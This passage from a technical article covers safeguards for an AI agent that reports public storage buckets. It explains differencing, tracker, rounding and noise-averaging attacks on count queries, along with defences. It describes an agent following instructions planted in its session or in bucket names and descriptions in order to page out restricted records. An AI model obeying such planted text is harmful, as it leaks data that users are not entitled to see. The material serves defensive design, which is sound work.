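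The researchers explain that the second kind often failed because agents didn't reliably read those fields during ordinary analysis. This is less reassuring for an inventory agent, since Google's search returns descriptions by default. Suppose six of 18 public buckets are described as test copies that reports should leave out. A model that reads the rows may report only 12 public buckets, while code that counts failed controls reports all 18.

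### A summary for "Which buckets are public?"

When the engineer asks this question, the program first sets the scope to her account. The code then checks her nine buckets and gives the model this summary:

```
{
  "control":            "public cannot read bucket",
  "accounts":           ["111122223333"],
  "results_from":       "09:00 today",
  "buckets_in_scope":   9,
  "passed":             7,
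  "failed":             2,
  "not_yet_checked":    0,
  "failed_by_severity": {"high": 1, "medium": 1, "low": 0},
  "examples": [
    {"name": "web-images", "severity": "high"},
    {"name": "press-kit",  "severity": "medium"}
  ],
  "more_failures_exist": false,
  "full_records":       "link to findings page; sign-in required"
}
```

The agent can use this to write, "Two of the nine buckets in account 111122223333 are publicly readable: `web-images` (high severity) and `press-kit` (medium)." The code counts unchecked buckets separately, which prevents the model from treating a new bucket as a pass. If she asks about several controls, the code returns a set of counts for each one.

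An analyst with authority over all 40 accounts gets the same fields with different contents:

| Field | Engineer | Security analyst |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accounts in scope | 1 | 40 |
| Buckets that fail | 2 of 9 | 18 of 300 |
| High, medium and low severity | 1, 1, 0 | 4, 9, 5 |
| Examples in the response | 2 | 5 |
| Failures only on the findings page | 0 | 13 |

The count gives the analyst an exact total without paging, so the limit on examples can be as low as five. The code still has to apply the scope first, then count the matching buckets before it limits the rows. Otherwise the analyst would read that five buckets are public even if there were more.

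The examples should come in a fixed order, such as highest severity first, and count towards the session budget. Otherwise the analyst, or an agent following text planted in his session, could collect all 18 by requesting five at a time with slightly different filters. The names could also contain planted instructions, since somebody chose them. As a precaution, the program could give the model "bucket 1" and "bucket 2" and insert the real names into the finished answer.

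The analyst views the full records separately, on the findings page. He opens it with his own sign-in, and the page checks his permissions again. The model receives only the link, so planted text can't make the model repeat the 13 records that were never in its context. The link must not grant access by itself, because an agent might send it to someone else.

### What counts still reveal

Counts limited to the engineer's own account tell her nothing about anyone else's assets. Counts become risky when an organisation gives people statistics about records they aren't entitled to see. Suppose the invented organisation lets every engineer see totals for all 40 accounts, so that teams can compare their progress, and lets them filter those totals. The engineer asks two questions:

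```
Public buckets in all accounts                              18
Public buckets in all accounts except 444455556666          17
```

The difference shows that the excluded account has exactly one public bucket. If she knows the names of that account's buckets, she can exclude one name at a time, and the count falls to 17 when she excludes the public one. Statisticians call this method differencing.

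The reconstruction attacks described earlier can use the same subtraction. Wang and colleagues conclude that a safeguard has to track what an agent discloses over a whole session, because checking each query separately can't detect the subtraction.

Government statisticians face the same problem when they publish tables about people and businesses, and they call their methods for dealing with it statistical disclosure control. Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, explain that even innocuous-looking statistics keep small traces of the records behind them, so someone who combines enough of them can infer facts about an individual. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026) notes that researchers have more and more opportunities to create their own tables from the underlying records; an agent that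 accepts free-form questions lets every employee do the same.

Background knowledge makes these attacks easier. The Government Analysis Function uses the term "response knowledge" for the possibility that someone looking at a table already knows that a particular person or business is in the data. Colleagues usually have this knowledge of an inventory because account and bucket names appear in tickets, code and documentation. If an account has three buckets and a table shows three failures, anyone who knows the buckets can tell without any subtraction that all three are public.

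### Hiding small groups

A common rule hides any count below a minimum, such as five. If the engineer asked directly about account 444455556666, the rule would hide the answer, because the count is one. But it allows both of her earlier questions, because their counts, 18 and 17, are above five.

Adding a maximum is the usual next step. InformIT's *Computer Security and Statistical Databases* explains that without one, a user can subtract the count for a very large group from the total to get the count for a small one. It adds that, in practice, databases do allow totals over all their records. A maximum wouldn't help in this case because, with 300 buckets, a rule that allows only counts from 5 to 295 still allows counts of 18 and 17.

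In 1979, Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, showed that such rules fail almost always. Their method pads a small group with a large one until the count is big enough to pass, then subtracts the padding. Suppose 120 of the 300 buckets are in Europe, and the engineer wants the hidden count for account 444455556666:

```
Buckets in Europe                                                120
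Buckets outside Europe                                           180
Buckets in Europe, or public in account 444455556666             120
Buckets outside Europe, or public in account 444455556666        181

120 + 181 − (120 + 180) = 1
```

The last two counts cover all 300 buckets once and count the public bucket a second time, so the subtraction leaves one. If the bucket were outside Europe, the counts would be 121 and 180, and the result would be the same. The condition "in Europe" is what Denning and colleagues call a general tracker. It works for any hidden group, and the person using it doesn't need to know anything about the records beforehand.

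Raising the minimum doesn't solve the problem. These four questions would still work if the rule blocked every count below 60 or above 240, but that rule would also block the answer that 18 buckets are public. Denning and colleagues likewise conclude that, for databases in general, severe limits on group size make the statistics useless without making the records secure.

Hiding small groups works better in a fixed table. Even there, the publisher has to hide more than one number, because a reader can work out a single hidden number by subtracting the visible ones from the total.

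### Rounding and random noise

Rounding changes counts slightly instead of hiding them. In conventional rounding, the publisher rounds every count to the nearest multiple of a base such as five. The engineer's two answers then become 20 and 15. Since equal counts would round to the same number, she still learns that the excluded account has at least one public bucket.

With a base of ten, both answers become 20, but she can still tell them apart by using her own buckets to find where the rounding changes. Seven of her buckets pass the control, so she asks for the number of buckets that are public or on a list of those seven. The true count is 18 + 7 = 25, which rounds to 30. With only six on the list, it is 24, which rounds to 20, so there must be 18 public buckets. When she excludes the other account and lists all seven, the count is 17 + 7 = 24, which rounds to 20, so that account has at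 least one public bucket.

More careful methods exist for fixed tables. *Statistical Disclosure Control*, a glossary from the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes controlled rounding, which chooses the rounded values so that every row and column still adds up to its published total. The sdcTools handbook chapter *Frequency tables* also covers the cell key method, which gives a count the same small, random-looking change whenever it covers the same records.

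The noise added to a count needs to stay the same when a query is repeated, because fresh noise is easy to remove. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) considers a system that adds −1, 0 or 1 at random to every answer. An attacker repeats the question and averages the answers. With noise this small, she may not need the average, because once she has received both 17 and 19, the true count can only be 18. If the three values are equally likely, ten repeats are enough to get both the lowest and highest possible answers about 97% of the time.

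Consistent noise can still leak information. *QuerySnout* (2022), which presents a way to discover attacks on query systems automatically, describes one against Diffix, whose noise depends on which records match a query. Two queries that match the same records get the same answer. The engineer could therefore ask for the number of public buckets with and without another account included. If the answers differed, the engineer would know that the account has a public bucket, even though both numbers are slightly wrong.

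### Fixed groupings and query auditing

All these attacks on filtered counts depend on the user choosing the groups. An organisation can avoid them by publishing only fixed groupings, such as one table of failures by control and severity for all 40 accounts. The engineer can still see that 18 buckets are public but can't exclude an account, pad a group or repeat a query with a new condition. This is the simplest good option for organisation-wide statistics.

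A summary still leaks information when its numbers change. If the total falls from 18 to 17 on the day the payments team announces that it has fixed a bucket, everyone learns that the bucket was public until then. This is fairly harmless, because the weakness is gone. It is worse if the total rises to 19 on the day a team launches a new service, because colleagues can then guess where the new public bucket is. Publishing the total weekly instead of daily combines more changes in each update, which makes such guesses less certain.

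Query auditing still allows free-form questions but compares each one with the user's earlier questions. After returning a count of 18, the program would refuse the question that excludes one account. But a refusal can reveal the answer. If the program computes both counts and refuses only when they differ by exactly one, the engineer can infer from each refusal that the excluded account has one public bucket.

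Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, propose that the program decide whether to refuse a new question without using its true answer. The user could then predict the refusal from what she already knows, so she learns nothing new from it. In the invented organisation, this could mean always refusing any query that excludes a single account, whether or not that account has public buckets. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) presents a method for several kinds of query, including sums, maximums and minimums.

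Auditing also makes the program refuse many harmless questions, and checking every combination of past answers can take too much computation when the query language is rich. Two colleagues can evade the audit by splitting the questions, so that one receives the 18 and the other the 17. To prevent this, the program would have to combine their histories, and one person's questions could then cause refusals for everyone else.

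### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on what an answer can reveal about any one record. Take two inventories, D and D′, that differ by a single bucket. A method K that adds random noise satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible answers:

```
Pr[K(D) in S]  ≤  e^ε × Pr[K(D′) in S]
```

A small ε makes the answers almost equally likely with or without the bucket, so each answer reveals little about it. For a count, a standard method adds noise with a typical size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the noise exceeds 10 about 37% of the time, so a true count of 18 could easily appear as 7 or 30. At ε = 1, the noise exceeds 3 only about 5% of the time, but the protection is weaker. Each further answer weakens the protection further because the values of ε add up.

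The guarantee also covers one record at a time, so protecting an account with nine buckets as strongly as a single bucket requires nine times as much noise. Noise of 90 hardly matters in a census count of a million, but it makes a count of 18 meaningless.

NIST, the US standards body, describes differential privacy as relatively mature and names the US Census Bureau among its successful users, but says that a lack of standards makes it harder to adopt. Its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) are meant to help organisations assess vendors' claims. An operator buying a differential privacy product for an inventory should ask whether the guarantee covers a single bucket or a whole account.

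### Which method suits a security team

A security team needs exact numbers most when few failures remain. If the team has fixed 16 of 18 public buckets, rounding to the nearest five turns the remaining two into zero, as does a rule that replaces small counts with zero. The team may then stop work while two buckets are still public.

| Method | Engineers who may see only organisation-wide statistics | Security team |
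|---|---|---|
| Hide counts below five | Fails if they can choose filters | Hides the last few failures |
| Rounding | Fails if they can choose filters | Can turn the last failures into zero |
| Fixed groupings | Good choice | Good for reports, too rigid for investigations |
| Query auditing | Possible, but refuses harmless questions | Blocks comparisons between accounts |
| Differential privacy | Too noisy for counts this small | Unsuitable |

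Exact counts over an authorised scope are the best choice for the security team. Its members are allowed to see the underlying records, so distorting the totals would hide nothing from them. Everyone else can have exact counts for their own accounts. If the organisation wants to share more, it can also give them a fixed table covering all its accounts.

### The cost for people who have to fix the assets

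Nobody can repair "18 public buckets" without knowing which ones they are. The engineer loses nothing, because the summary's examples include both of her failing buckets, but she also gains little, because the scope had already excluded the other 16. Summaries protect most in the analyst's sessions, where a planted instruction could otherwise reach records from all 40 accounts, but a missing record also does the most harm there.

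The findings page gives the analyst the whole list, but the agent can no longer help him study it because it has only five examples in its context. It could easily miss that six of the public buckets came from the same deployment script and that one change would fix them all.

A tool can recover part of this by storing the 18 records outside the context under a result number. The agent can then have the code count them by owner or by the script that created them, or open a repair ticket for each one, without receiving the records. The operator should offer only fixed operations like these, because a free-form filter on the stored result would let the model extract it piece by piece. Opening tickets changes another system, so it should require the analyst's approval.

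During an incident, counts alone would slow an investigator down, so the organisation can authorise access to the full records for that session. The code should still remove descriptions and other free text that the investigation doesn't need.
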